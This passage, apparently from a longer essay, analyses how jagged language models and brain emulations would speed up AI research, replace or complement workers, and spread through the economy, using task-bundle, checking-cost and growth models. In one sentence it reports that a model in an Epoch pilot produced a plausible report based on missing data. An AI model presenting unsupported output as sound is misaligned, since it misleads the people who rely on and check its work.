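When models are 100 times faster than people at everything else, removing the last 5 percent of slow work makes research about six times faster in a single step. A jagged profile can therefore hide how close a large acceleration is. It also gives companies a strong reason to work on the weak spots. With the original shares, doubling the speed of the fast part would raise the overall speedup from 3.1 to 3.5 times, while doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to 5.

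The sum assumes that every piece of research needs the same mixture of fast and slow work. Researchers can often change the mixture. A team that can run experiments cheaply may try twenty ideas instead of spending a week working out which one is best. Kwa allows for this with a standard formula from economics. If a share $\beta$ of the work becomes $g$ times faster, research as a whole becomes

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma - 1} + (1 - \beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma - 1)}$$

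times faster, where $\sigma$ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. When $\sigma$ is 0 they can't replace each other at all, and the formula reduces to the sum above, with its 3.1 and its limit of four. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the same tenfold gain on 75 percent of the work gives 4.2, and the limit rises to 16. As $\sigma$ approaches 1, the result approaches $10^{0.75}$, or 5.6, and there is no limit.

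Kwa argues that a strict bottleneck doesn't fit Anthropic's data. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, and needed code and other work in fixed proportions, their code output could at most have doubled. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that AI probably makes the company's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

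This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree with it. Its weak point is its reliance on the amount of code written. AI may use more lines than a person for the same task, and it encourages people to make things they don't need, so eight times as much code could be worth far less than eight times as much. Kwa accepts this but still thinks a figure below two is unlikely. Some slack in the proportions seems certain, but how much matters a great deal, and lines of code measure it poorly.

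Computing power also limits progress, because researchers need it for their experiments and agents can't create more of it just by thinking. Kwa cites a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the researchers' speed-up to the power 0.55 multiplied by the growth in computing to the power 0.45. Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast would then speed up progress by only 1.77 times if computing power stayed the same.

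Computing power would limit a team of fast ems much sooner, because nothing else would hold the team back. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person does all its thinking at that speed, including the decisions that language models leave to people. If the slow 25 percent consists of 15 percent judgement and 10 percent waiting for experiments, language models that are ten times faster at the rest would speed research up by a factor of 3.1. The ems would speed it up by a factor of $1/(0.9/1000 + 0.1)$, or about 9.9, almost the highest that the waiting allows. To compete, language models would need to acquire the missing judgement, and at ten times human speed they would then reach a factor of 5.3.

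Ems would also have an unusual reason to change the mixture of thought and experiments. A day-long training run would take years by their clock, so it would be worth thinking very hard about which run to start. Greenblatt's formula allows for substituting thought for experiments, and it gives a 45-fold increase in progress with the same computers when thought is a thousand times faster. Nobody has data from anywhere near that range. The gain would be smaller if the ems ran on computers that the experiments needed.

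An em has the abilities of the person it copies, however fast it runs. Language models that speed up AI research help to produce better language models, so people expect the process to reinforce itself. If Hanson is right that brains are hard to redesign, ems that studied their own brains could make only modest changes to them. They would probably achieve more by designing faster chips for themselves or by working on language models.

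## How each kind of worker would replace human labour

An employer can replace a person once something cheaper does the job well enough. A brain emulation could be a *substitute* for a whole worker. A language model that does only part of a job can also be a *complement*, making the remaining human work more valuable.

### Hanson's all-or-nothing argument

Some new technologies replace older ones almost completely, while others share the market with them for centuries. Asphalt now carries most road traffic, but people still walk despite having cars and still build with wood despite having steel. Hanson explained this difference on Overcoming Bias by comparing a technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another.

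An em's advantage over people should vary little from job to job, because it would have the abilities of the people it replaced. Suppose ems cost on average 10 percent more than the people they could replace, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across jobs. If the costs follow a bell curve, ems are cheaper in only 2 percent of jobs. If their average cost then falls to 10 percent below that of people, they are cheaper in 98 percent. Ordinary software is far better than people at some tasks and useless at others, so its relative cost should vary much more. With a standard deviation of 100 points, the same fall in average cost would raise the share of jobs in which software is cheaper only from 46 to 54 percent.

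Hanson calls ems an "all-or-nothing tech" and expects them to displace almost everyone within a short period once they cost less than human wages. An insurer that pays a claims handler $6,000 a month has no reason to use an em that costs $6,600 a month, but it has a strong reason to switch if the cost falls to $5,400.

The small spread is the weak point of this argument, because an em needs an expensive body for some jobs and none for others, and some customers would pay extra to deal with a living person. With a spread of 50 points, the same fall in cost would raise ems' share of jobs only from 42 to 58 percent. But Hanson also expects ems to become much cheaper than people soon after they arrive. At 90 percent cheaper, they would take 96 percent of jobs even with the wider spread, so his conclusion depends more on how fast the cost falls than on how closely ems resemble people.

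*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that some researchers expect language models to become *drop-in remote workers*, AI systems that could take over a remote employee's job without changes to the organisation. A good brain emulation would be a drop-in remote worker from the start.

Hanson also concludes that ems would take back work that people had lost to software. Suppose a claims handler's letter costs an insurer $40 and is worth $60, while a template letter costs $1 and is worth $30. The insurer gains $20 from the handler's letter and $29 from the template, so it uses the template. If an em could write the handler's letter for $4, the insurer would gain $56, so it would give the work to this emulated human mind rather than to a living person or the template. In this example, the insurer chose software because it was cheap, and ems would share much of that advantage because they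 would run on the same hardware.

He had ordinary software in mind. If a language model can write a letter worth $55 for ten cents, the em's advantage shrinks to about a dollar, and it disappears if the em's price is a little higher. Ems also could not take back arithmetic, which software already does better than any person. They would mostly take back work that needs judgement or memory of earlier dealings.

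### A job with ten tasks

Most economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist detects abnormalities, checks them against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, talks to other doctors and signs the report. A machine that reads scans does one of these tasks.

The tasks in a job often depend on one another. The economist Michael Kremer called production of this kind *O-ring* production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Every part has to work, so the chance that the whole job succeeds is the product of the chances for each task. Here is an example with ten tasks:

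| Who does the job | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person, or her em | $0.95^{10}$ | 0.60 |
| A language model with one weak task | $0.99^9 \times 0.50$ | 0.46 |
| The model, with a person on the weak task | $0.99^9 \times 0.95$ | 0.87 |
| The model alone, after its weak task improves | $0.99^9 \times 0.95$ | 0.87 |

The language model is better than the person at nine tasks out of ten but still worse at the job as a whole. Together they do much better than either alone. Coey uses a similar economic model to argue that jaggedness can be good for the economy. If employers can cheaply assign each task to whoever is better at it, they benefit from AI long before it matches people at everything.

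The partnership ends when the model's success rate on its weak task reaches 0.95, because the person then adds nothing. It would probably end sooner, since she has to be paid. Suppose a perfectly done job is worth $10,000 and her help with the weak task costs $500. Once the model's success rate on that task passes about 0.90, the errors she prevents are worth less than $500. The employer then goes from needing her on every job to not needing her at all, even though the model improved gradually.

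A person could not form such a partnership with her own em, because they would be equally good at all ten tasks. The employer would choose whichever was cheaper. But her em could replace her in the partnership with the language model, and the two programs would succeed 87 percent of the time without a living person. If ems arrive after language models have taken most tasks, they will compete with people for the remaining work.

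Even the partnership threatens many jobs. If each task takes an hour, a person who used to complete one job in ten hours can now do the one task the model does poorly for ten jobs, so demand would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone busy. A law firm might find many new clients by lowering its prices, but getting better at settling storm claims won't bring an insurer ten times as many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, points out that there might instead be less work and fewer workers.

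### What people do with the time they save

A person who has only one task left can also do it more carefully. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks machines have not taken over, and the quality of each task depends on the time spent on it.

For example, suppose the person's failure rate on a task is 5 percent divided by the number of hours she spends on it. If she spends all ten hours on the model's weak task, her failure rate falls to 0.5 percent, and the chance that the whole job succeeds rises from 0.87 to 0.91. On a $10,000 job, this increase is worth about $411. It takes her nine extra hours, so the employer should pay for them only if she costs less than $46 an hour and has no other jobs waiting.

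Her care on the tenth task is worth more because the other nine go well. If they usually failed, doing the tenth perfectly would rarely make the whole job succeed. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when only some of their tasks are automated, and that common measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate displacement when its tasks depend on one another. Those measures add up the tasks AI could do, as though each affected employment separately.

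The same dependence can make automation sudden. Suppose an employer can buy a separate machine for each of the nine tasks, and each machine raises the success rate on its task from 0.95 to 0.99. Ignoring any time saved, the first machine raises the expected value of a $10,000 job by $252. All nine raise it by $2,691, an average of $299 each. If each machine costs $280 per job, the employer would lose money by buying only one but gain by buying all nine. A small fall in price or a small improvement in quality can therefore lead an employer who had bought no machines to buy all nine.

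### Can employers regroup the tasks?

The ten-task partnership works only if the employer can give the model's weak task to someone else. Suppose instead that one worker has to do all ten tasks. If the person and the model cost the same, the employer will choose the person, at 0.60, over the model, at 0.46. That choice stays the same as the model's performance on its weak task improves from 0.50 to 0.65. Just above 0.65, the model overtakes the person, who loses all ten tasks at once. If jobs can't be divided, a jagged model replaces people as abruptly as an em would, without a period of partnership.

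Most jobs can be split between a model and a person, but splitting them requires handovers that can fail. The person doing the task the model is weak at needs to know what has happened so far, and the model then needs her decision. If each handover works 97 percent of the time, the pair's success rate drops from 87 to 82 percent. The pair would still do better than the person working alone unless each handover failed more than about 17 percent of the time.

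Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that this cost can matter as much as which tasks AI can do, because employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks. A summary of a Princeton talk lists things that hold tasks together: people may need to coordinate their actions, what they learn in one task may help with another, or the employer may be able to measure only the combined result. For example, a claims handler who talks to a broker learns things that help her judge the written claim. If an AI agent takes over those conversations, she may become worse at judging claims.

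Radiology is the usual example of a strong bundle. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Useful AI can therefore spread through an occupation without replacing its workers. The example is weaker evidence about bundles, because an ageing population's need for more scans would have raised demand for radiologists anyway.

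Employers can also create new jobs from the tasks that remain. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) predicts that employers will split a job if the machine has standardised interfaces, but may widen it if the machine needs the worker's own context. For example, if an agent produces claim summaries that anyone can use, the insurer can employ one person to look for fraud and another to talk to claimants. If the agent is useful only to someone who knows the history of each claim, the same handler will probably use it and take on more of the process. Employers can also keep a senior job and eliminate the junior one that used to include the automated task.

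Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why a person may lose even a task that she does better than AI. In their model, a person has to check AI's work whenever it passes from the machine back to her. If AI does several steps in a row, she checks only the last. Suppose that settling a claim has three steps:

1. An agent summarises the file, and gets it right 90 percent of the time.
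2. A person judges in 15 minutes whether the claimant's account is plausible, or an agent does so with a 60 percent success rate.
3. An agent drafts the decision, and gets it right 90 percent of the time.

Each check takes ten minutes, and the agent tries again after a failure. The person would spend an average of $10/0.6$, or 17 minutes, checking the agent's judgements before getting an acceptable one, so making the judgement herself would be faster if that were the only step. But she then has to check the summary and the draft separately, at about 11 minutes each, which brings her time on the claim to 37 minutes, including the judgement. If the agent does all three steps and she checks them together, its chance of success is $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.9$, or 49 percent, and she spends about 21 minutes checking.

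In this example, improving the agent's judgement from 10 to 30 percent would save the insurer nothing, because the person would still do that step. Above about 33 percent, the insurer would give the whole sequence to the agent, and every further improvement would save time. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect long periods in which better AI has little effect, followed by sudden reorganisation. They also find that AI is more likely to do a given step in workflows where it does the neighbouring steps. This fits their model, but the same pattern could arise if some workplaces use AI more readily than others.

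The calculation assumes that a ten-minute check reveals a bad judgement, but it may not. For example, GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment at Epoch produced a plausible report based on missing data. If mistakes made in the middle of a task are hard to see at the end, it is worth keeping a person in the middle for longer.

### Making AI less jagged can help or hurt workers

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) show that people do not always lose when AI improves at the things people do better. In their model, AI has more of one kind of knowledge and people have more of the other, and a problem may require both. Nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. Because computing is plentiful and human time is scarce, the AI tries first and passes the problems it fails to solve to a person.

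Suppose that an agent knows more law than a claims handler but is worse at judging people. It receives 100 claims, settles 60 and passes on 40, of which she settles 20. If she had worked on all kinds of claims without the agent, she would have settled 40 percent of them. Her success rate is now 50 percent, because the agent has removed many claims that were beyond her. In the model, her success rate on the claims she receives is also the value of her time. The table shows how it can change when the agent improves:

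| The agent's abilities | Claims it settles | Claims it passes on | Claims she settles | Her success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At first | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Better at law | 70 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Better with people, mostly on claims she could not settle | 72 | 28 | 16 | 57% |
| Better with people, mostly on claims she used to settle | 72 | 28 | 12 | 43% |

If the agent improves at law, it becomes more jagged, and the human worker's time becomes more valuable because the agent takes only claims on which she would have failed. If it improves at judging people, it becomes less jagged, and the effect on the value of her time depends on which claims it takes. If most of them required more law than she knew, she wastes less time on hopeless cases.

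This can happen only if the two of them can't fully combine what they know. Suppose instead that the agent can explain the law to her and she can supply the judgement, so together they settle 35 of the original 40 referrals. If the agent then gets better with people and settles 12 more claims alone, all 12 are ones they would have settled together. The share of her referrals that get settled falls from 35 out of 40 (88 percent) to 23 out of 28 (82 percent). Ide and Talamàs prove that under such perfect integration, an improvement in AI's weak area always makes human labour less valuable. Good teamwork between people and AI therefore makes human work more valuable now, but also more likely to lose value when the next model arrives.

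The model measures the value of an hour of human work and assumes that there is always another problem to work on, but the insurer in the example has only 100 claims. When the agent passes 28 claims to the handler instead of 40, the insurer needs 30 percent less of her time, even if each hour is worth more. The results also hold only while the person is still better in one area. Once the agent matches the handler's judgement and surpasses her in law, it will never pass on a claim that she could settle alone.

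Her em would reach that point immediately. If it tried every claim first, it would fail on roughly the same ones she would, so she could do little with the claims it left. A surgeon's em could still complement a lawyer because their knowledge differs, just as human specialists can help each other.

Ide and Talamàs also criticise the common practice of measuring people's contribution by comparing AI working alone with AI working with a person. This difference can shrink without an hour of human work becoming less useful. At first, the agent settles 60 claims alone and 80 with the handler's help, a difference of 20. After the favourable improvement in judging people, it settles 72 alone and 88 with her help, a difference of 16, but her success rate rises from 50 to 57 percent.

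### Would smoother AI replace people suddenly?

Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged AI will tend to complement people, who keep an advantage wherever it is weak. They think that smoother systems, whose strengths and weaknesses are closer to the human pattern, may have little effect on employment until they become cheaper than people for the same quality of work, and may then replace workers rapidly and wholesale. An em would be very smooth by this definition, so their hypothesis agrees with Hanson's about ems. They did not test it, and they allow that a jagged system could replace workers in some sectors early if even its weakest abilities were good enough for the work.

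The models described here support part of the hypothesis. A jagged system can complement people as long as people are better at a necessary task and employers can separate that task from the rest. But jaggedness does not guarantee gradual change, because a jagged system can suddenly take over a whole job if the job cannot be divided, or a whole chain of tasks if the system becomes reliable enough.

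Even if models replace people suddenly in one job, the change could be gradual or sudden across the economy, depending on whether the same weakness in the models keeps people in many jobs. Suppose there are ten kinds of office job, and a different weakness keeps people in each. If developers fix one weakness a year, one kind of job becomes replaceable each year. If the obstacle in all ten is instead that models can't retain what they learn from experience, one improvement makes them all replaceable at once.

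### What the employment data show

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000 since October. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Even if all of these layoffs were in the United States, they would equal about one in 700 of the 148 million US jobs that OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covers.

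The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway. When employees leave, it may also give their work to an agent instead of hiring replacements, which reduces employment without layoffs. Young people would notice this first. Tawil cites a November 2025 Stanford study which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to others, while older workers were unaffected. Other researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. If the finding is right, it resembles Gans's case in which a firm keeps the senior job and eliminates the junior one.

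Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients buy single pieces of work and can stop at any time. In the year after ChatGPT's release, postings for writing "About Us" pages fell by 50 percent and those for translation between Western languages fell by 30 percent, according to CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, which reports on a study of more than three million postings. Clients can hand these short tasks to a model without reorganising anything.

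The broader decline is smaller. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork, up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7 percent. A freelancer's education, ratings and experience together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became more useful. One would expect this shift if a model helps a mediocre writer produce work as good as an experienced writer's, though the freelancers who remain may also differ from those who left.

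*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared the work people do with ChatGPT to the work clients request on Upwork. In 43 of 63 categories, the pattern fitted simple substitution, in which categories relatively common in ChatGPT use lost share of freelance postings and the others gained share. Content writing postings fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall, while video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. The other 20 categories went the opposite way. Web development, for instance, was rare in ChatGPT conversations but lost more share in the latest year than any other category. Perhaps clients now build websites with coding agents, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations might miss.

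The best evidence that clients regroup tasks comes from postings that involve AI. Chin and colleagues found that task pairs clients had rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4 percent of all pairs in AI-related postings and 2.4 percent in others. In nearly all the unusual pairs in AI-related postings, both tasks had been common separately, so clients were mostly combining familiar work in new ways. AI-related projects also had budgets about 52 percent higher than similar projects without AI. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, while freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours per contract. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects, as they would if AI complemented the human work in them.

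These figures come from researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI creates work for freelancers. The comparison by category uses each category's share of postings, which can rise while the category shrinks if the others shrink faster. Clients who choose AI-related projects may also be more ambitious people who would have had bigger budgets anyway.

Employment data cannot show whether the partnership between people and AI will last. In the ten-task job, the employer needs the person whether the model's success rate on the weak task is 0.50 or 0.85. Employment looks the same in both cases, although at 0.85 she is close to losing all her work. Unemployment would also stay low if companies were slow to adopt models that could already replace people, or if new jobs appeared as fast as old ones vanished. No ems exist, so employment data cannot test Hanson's predictions about them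 either.

Tests of complete jobs give earlier warning than unemployment figures, because they show how close models are to working without a human partner. The best agent's automation rate on freelance projects has risen about sixfold since October 2025, although clients still need a person for most of them. That rise hardly shows in the unemployment figures.

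## How fast each kind of worker would spread

Machines would spread through the economy fastest if they could take over people's jobs without the jobs having to change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a *drop-in remote worker* in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. It would join a company like a new employee, message colleagues, use the same software, and work alone for weeks to finish a big project. He thought AI was on course to reach this level by 2027.

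Aschenbrenner also predicted a "sonic boom". Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to fit today's models into their business, but a drop-in worker would require far less. If developers build one before companies have finished integrating today's models, the economic value of AI could jump.

Language models could quickly become able to fill existing jobs without changes to those jobs if their remaining weaknesses disappeared at about the same time. An agent that can do everything except remember Monday's decisions still needs someone to arrange the job around its memory. A brain emulation could fill existing jobs almost by definition, because companies already design their training, software and supervision for human minds.

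Toner doubts that a drop-in worker will arrive before AI has transformed much else. Until then, she expects organisations that can change their processes to have a large advantage, especially new ones with few old habits to give up. Suppose a new insurer builds its claims department around agents and employs four people where an older rival employs a hundred. A drop-in worker that arrives three years later can replace only four people there. If the new insurer has also taken most of the rival's customers, the drop-in worker won't cause much of a boom. Aschenbrenner's prediction therefore depends on companies being slow to learn how to use uneven systems.

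### Finding out where a jagged system works

A company that adopts an uneven language model has to find out which work the model does well, check its output, and redesign people's jobs around the rest. Joshua Gans modelled the search for reliable uses in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

In his model, every task is a point on a line, and similar tasks are close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. Because the right answer wanders randomly along the line, estimates are less reliable far from a known point. For a task at $x$, between known points at $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

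$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and its average over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$. A user who relies on the AI gets a payoff of $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is small if mistakes do a lot of harm, and a user who doesn't rely on it gets zero. Users know how good the AI is overall, but not where the gaps are.

Gans compares the known points to the pillars of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres long, but a person crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on is 6.8 metres long on average. Users likewise encounter an AI's large gaps more often than a count of the gaps would suggest.

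Putting these spans into the payoff formula with $q = 1$ shows how this affects adoption:

| Lengths of the gaps | Payoff predicted from the average gap | Payoff from using the AI for everything | Payoff from using it only in gaps where it helps on average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 and 8 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With the longer gaps, the AI looks worth adopting, but it harms anyone who uses it for everything. Someone who knows where the gaps are can still benefit. Doubling the number of known points makes the AI worth using everywhere, so knowing where the gaps are no longer helps. But 80 percent of tasks still fall in the larger gaps, where the average error is four times as large as in the smaller ones. If mistakes were twice as harmful, using the improved AI for everything would again have a payoff of −0.13. A better model can therefore spread quickly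 where mistakes do little harm and still be a bad purchase for a hospital.

The engineer's mistake is counting spans instead of metres. A company could avoid the same mistake by testing a model on a representative sample of its own work, as Epoch tried to do with its staff's tasks, because public benchmarks rarely match the work of any one company.

Gans also shows that when tasks differ in many ways, users are slow to learn which ones an AI does reliably. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the roof is flat, produce 1,024 kinds of insurance claim, and the insurer would want to see the agent handle several of each. If the staff stop giving it fire claims after a few bad results, they won't notice when a new version handles them well. A manager would have much less to learn about an em, since she has spent her life finding out what people are good and bad at.

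### The cost of checking

An insurer that doesn't know where its agent fails can check everything the agent does. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will become the main limit on growth, because computing keeps making tasks cheaper to automate but people still need time to check the results. They think chatbots, pictures and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge them in seconds.

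Suppose an insurer has five employees who each spend 40 hours a week checking an agent's decisions on claims, at ten minutes a decision. Together they can check 1,200 a week. If the agent goes from producing 1,200 decisions a week to 50,000, the insurer gains nothing unless it lets the other 48,800 go out unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to use work without checking it. Suppose each unchecked decision saves an insurer $60, but 5 percent of these decisions are wrong, and each wrong one causes $2,000 of harm. The harm then averages $100 per decision. If claimants bear three quarters of it, the insurer gains an average of $35 per decision, while the insurer and claimants together lose $40. The difficulty of checking may therefore lead companies to adopt bad work quickly instead of slowing adoption. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make companies pay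 for such harm.

They also expect a shortage of people who can check the agents' work. Junior staff learn to judge difficult cases by doing routine ones, which agents are likely to take over first. Experts who write down how they make decisions also help train their own replacements.

The argument is theoretical, and it probably overstates the cost of checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable format, and an insurer can check a random sample of its claims. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give the error rate to within about two percentage points, even if the agent made 50,000 decisions. But the insurer still won't know which of the unsampled decisions are wrong, and it could easily miss a rare mistake that costs millions. It could ask another AI to check them all, though Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems often overlook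 the same errors.

Ems would change Catalini and colleagues' argument more than better language models would. In their argument, human judgement is expensive because it takes a living person's time, but an insurer with ems could copy its best auditor a thousand times and run the copies fast. The copies would all miss whatever the original misses, but companies could still adopt language models much faster if they had ems to check them.

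### Cautious institutions and impatient users

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish *deployment*, which makes a system available, from *diffusion*, which depends on how much people use it and for what. A developer can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people almost instantly. But nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on a given day.

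Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and then organisations and institutions adapt. Better AI research speeds up the first stage, but the last may require new laws or agreement among many organisations. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

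Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Institutions have good reason to be cautious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

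AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT without waiting for that approval. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two studies must have counted different things, and neither shows how much the chatbot changed the doctors' decisions.

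Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how to measure use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take the small share of hours as evidence that AI is spreading slowly. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

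These figures are old, and people now use AI far more. The clearest example of heavy use in 2026 is AI companies, such as Anthropic, where the amount of merged code rose eightfold. But AI spreads most easily at these companies, because their employees understand the models, much of their work is already text, and few regulators limit how they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept Anthropic's figure and still expect hospitals to take decades to adopt AI.

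In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan says he thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences. He would change his mind if training on games and simulations carried over well to such work. Cotra points out that AI's first drastic effects could come from a single bold user, even though the most cautious adopters determine when it takes the last job. Both could be right, since AI could change a few industries within months while the average company takes much longer.

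An em would need much less of the learning that Narayanan describes. He and Kapoor say developers needed more than two decades of repeated testing and improvement to make cars drive themselves. The AI Futures Project observes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. An em of an experienced driver would already know how to drive and would only have to get used to the car's controls.

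### When one repair releases many uses

Language models could also spread in jumps. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the 2023 experiment with consultants, argues in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that a single weakness can hold back many uses at once. For over a year, models had been able to summarise a book for a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google combined a capable model with an image generator that could draw legible text, making it possible to produce whole slides as pictures in almost any style.

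People could use the new slides immediately because they already knew what slides were for. The slides would have spread more slowly if people had also needed to reorganise their work or get a regulator's permission.

Very small gaps in what a model can do can stop a company from fully automating a job. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, which would have taken people about 12 years of work. The model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. This caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but the reviews still needed a human expert. Giving the model access to files and email might remove that need for every review at once.

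Some other obstacles would remain however much the model improved. Even if AI finds promising drugs ten times faster, doctors still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and wait to see what happens. Mollick expects approval to replace discovery as the slowest step.

### Growth when machines can do everything, or almost everything

Hanson expected an economy of ems to double every few weeks or months. He roughly estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industry developed. The doubling time fell by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of 67. Another fall of similar size would reduce it to between three weeks and three months.

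Two earlier transitions are weak evidence for a third, but Hanson also proposes a mechanism. If an economy today doubles its machines, it still has the same number of people to run them, so each additional machine adds less to output. An em economy can also make more workers, by building more computers and copying ems onto them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, predict much slower growth from AI. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest ones, which they call *weak links*, limit total output. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share $s$ of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

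$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With their preferred value of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

That figure applies if the displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining human jobs, were equally good at them and doubled the labour there, the same model would give a rise of about 48 percent. This would still be a one-time increase, after which the remaining tasks would limit output again. With 95 percent of the economy automated, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5 percent, which might include teaching kindergarten or caring for a confused dementia patient at night.

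Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, it passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. Income can't actually become infinite, so the result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

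These dates depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

One of the weak links in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is deciding which hypothesis to test, which people still have to do however fast computers calculate. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but still expects only modest effects on growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the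 fastest scenario of another version of Jones's paper. The difference comes mostly from expecting automation to happen sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider dispute largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

Hanson and Jones disagree less than the growth rates they predict suggest, because they describe different workers. Ems with good robot bodies could do every task that people do, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes in that case. Growth is slow in their model when machines are extremely good at most tasks but can't do the rest.

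Language models would therefore have to improve at the tasks they do worst to have the same effect as ems. Further progress in mathematics would help mainly if it led to something the models now lack, such as better robots or lasting memory. Companies could also eliminate some of the tasks that models do badly by changing what they sell. For example, an insurer could pay a fixed sum whenever the wind at a customer's address passes a certain speed, so nobody would have to assess the damage.

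People would also have to stop checking every result. Suppose a diagnosis used to take a doctor 30 minutes, and the law requires her to spend three minutes reviewing and signing each one an AI makes. She could then approve at most ten times as many diagnoses as before, even if the AI were always right.

### What could slow ems

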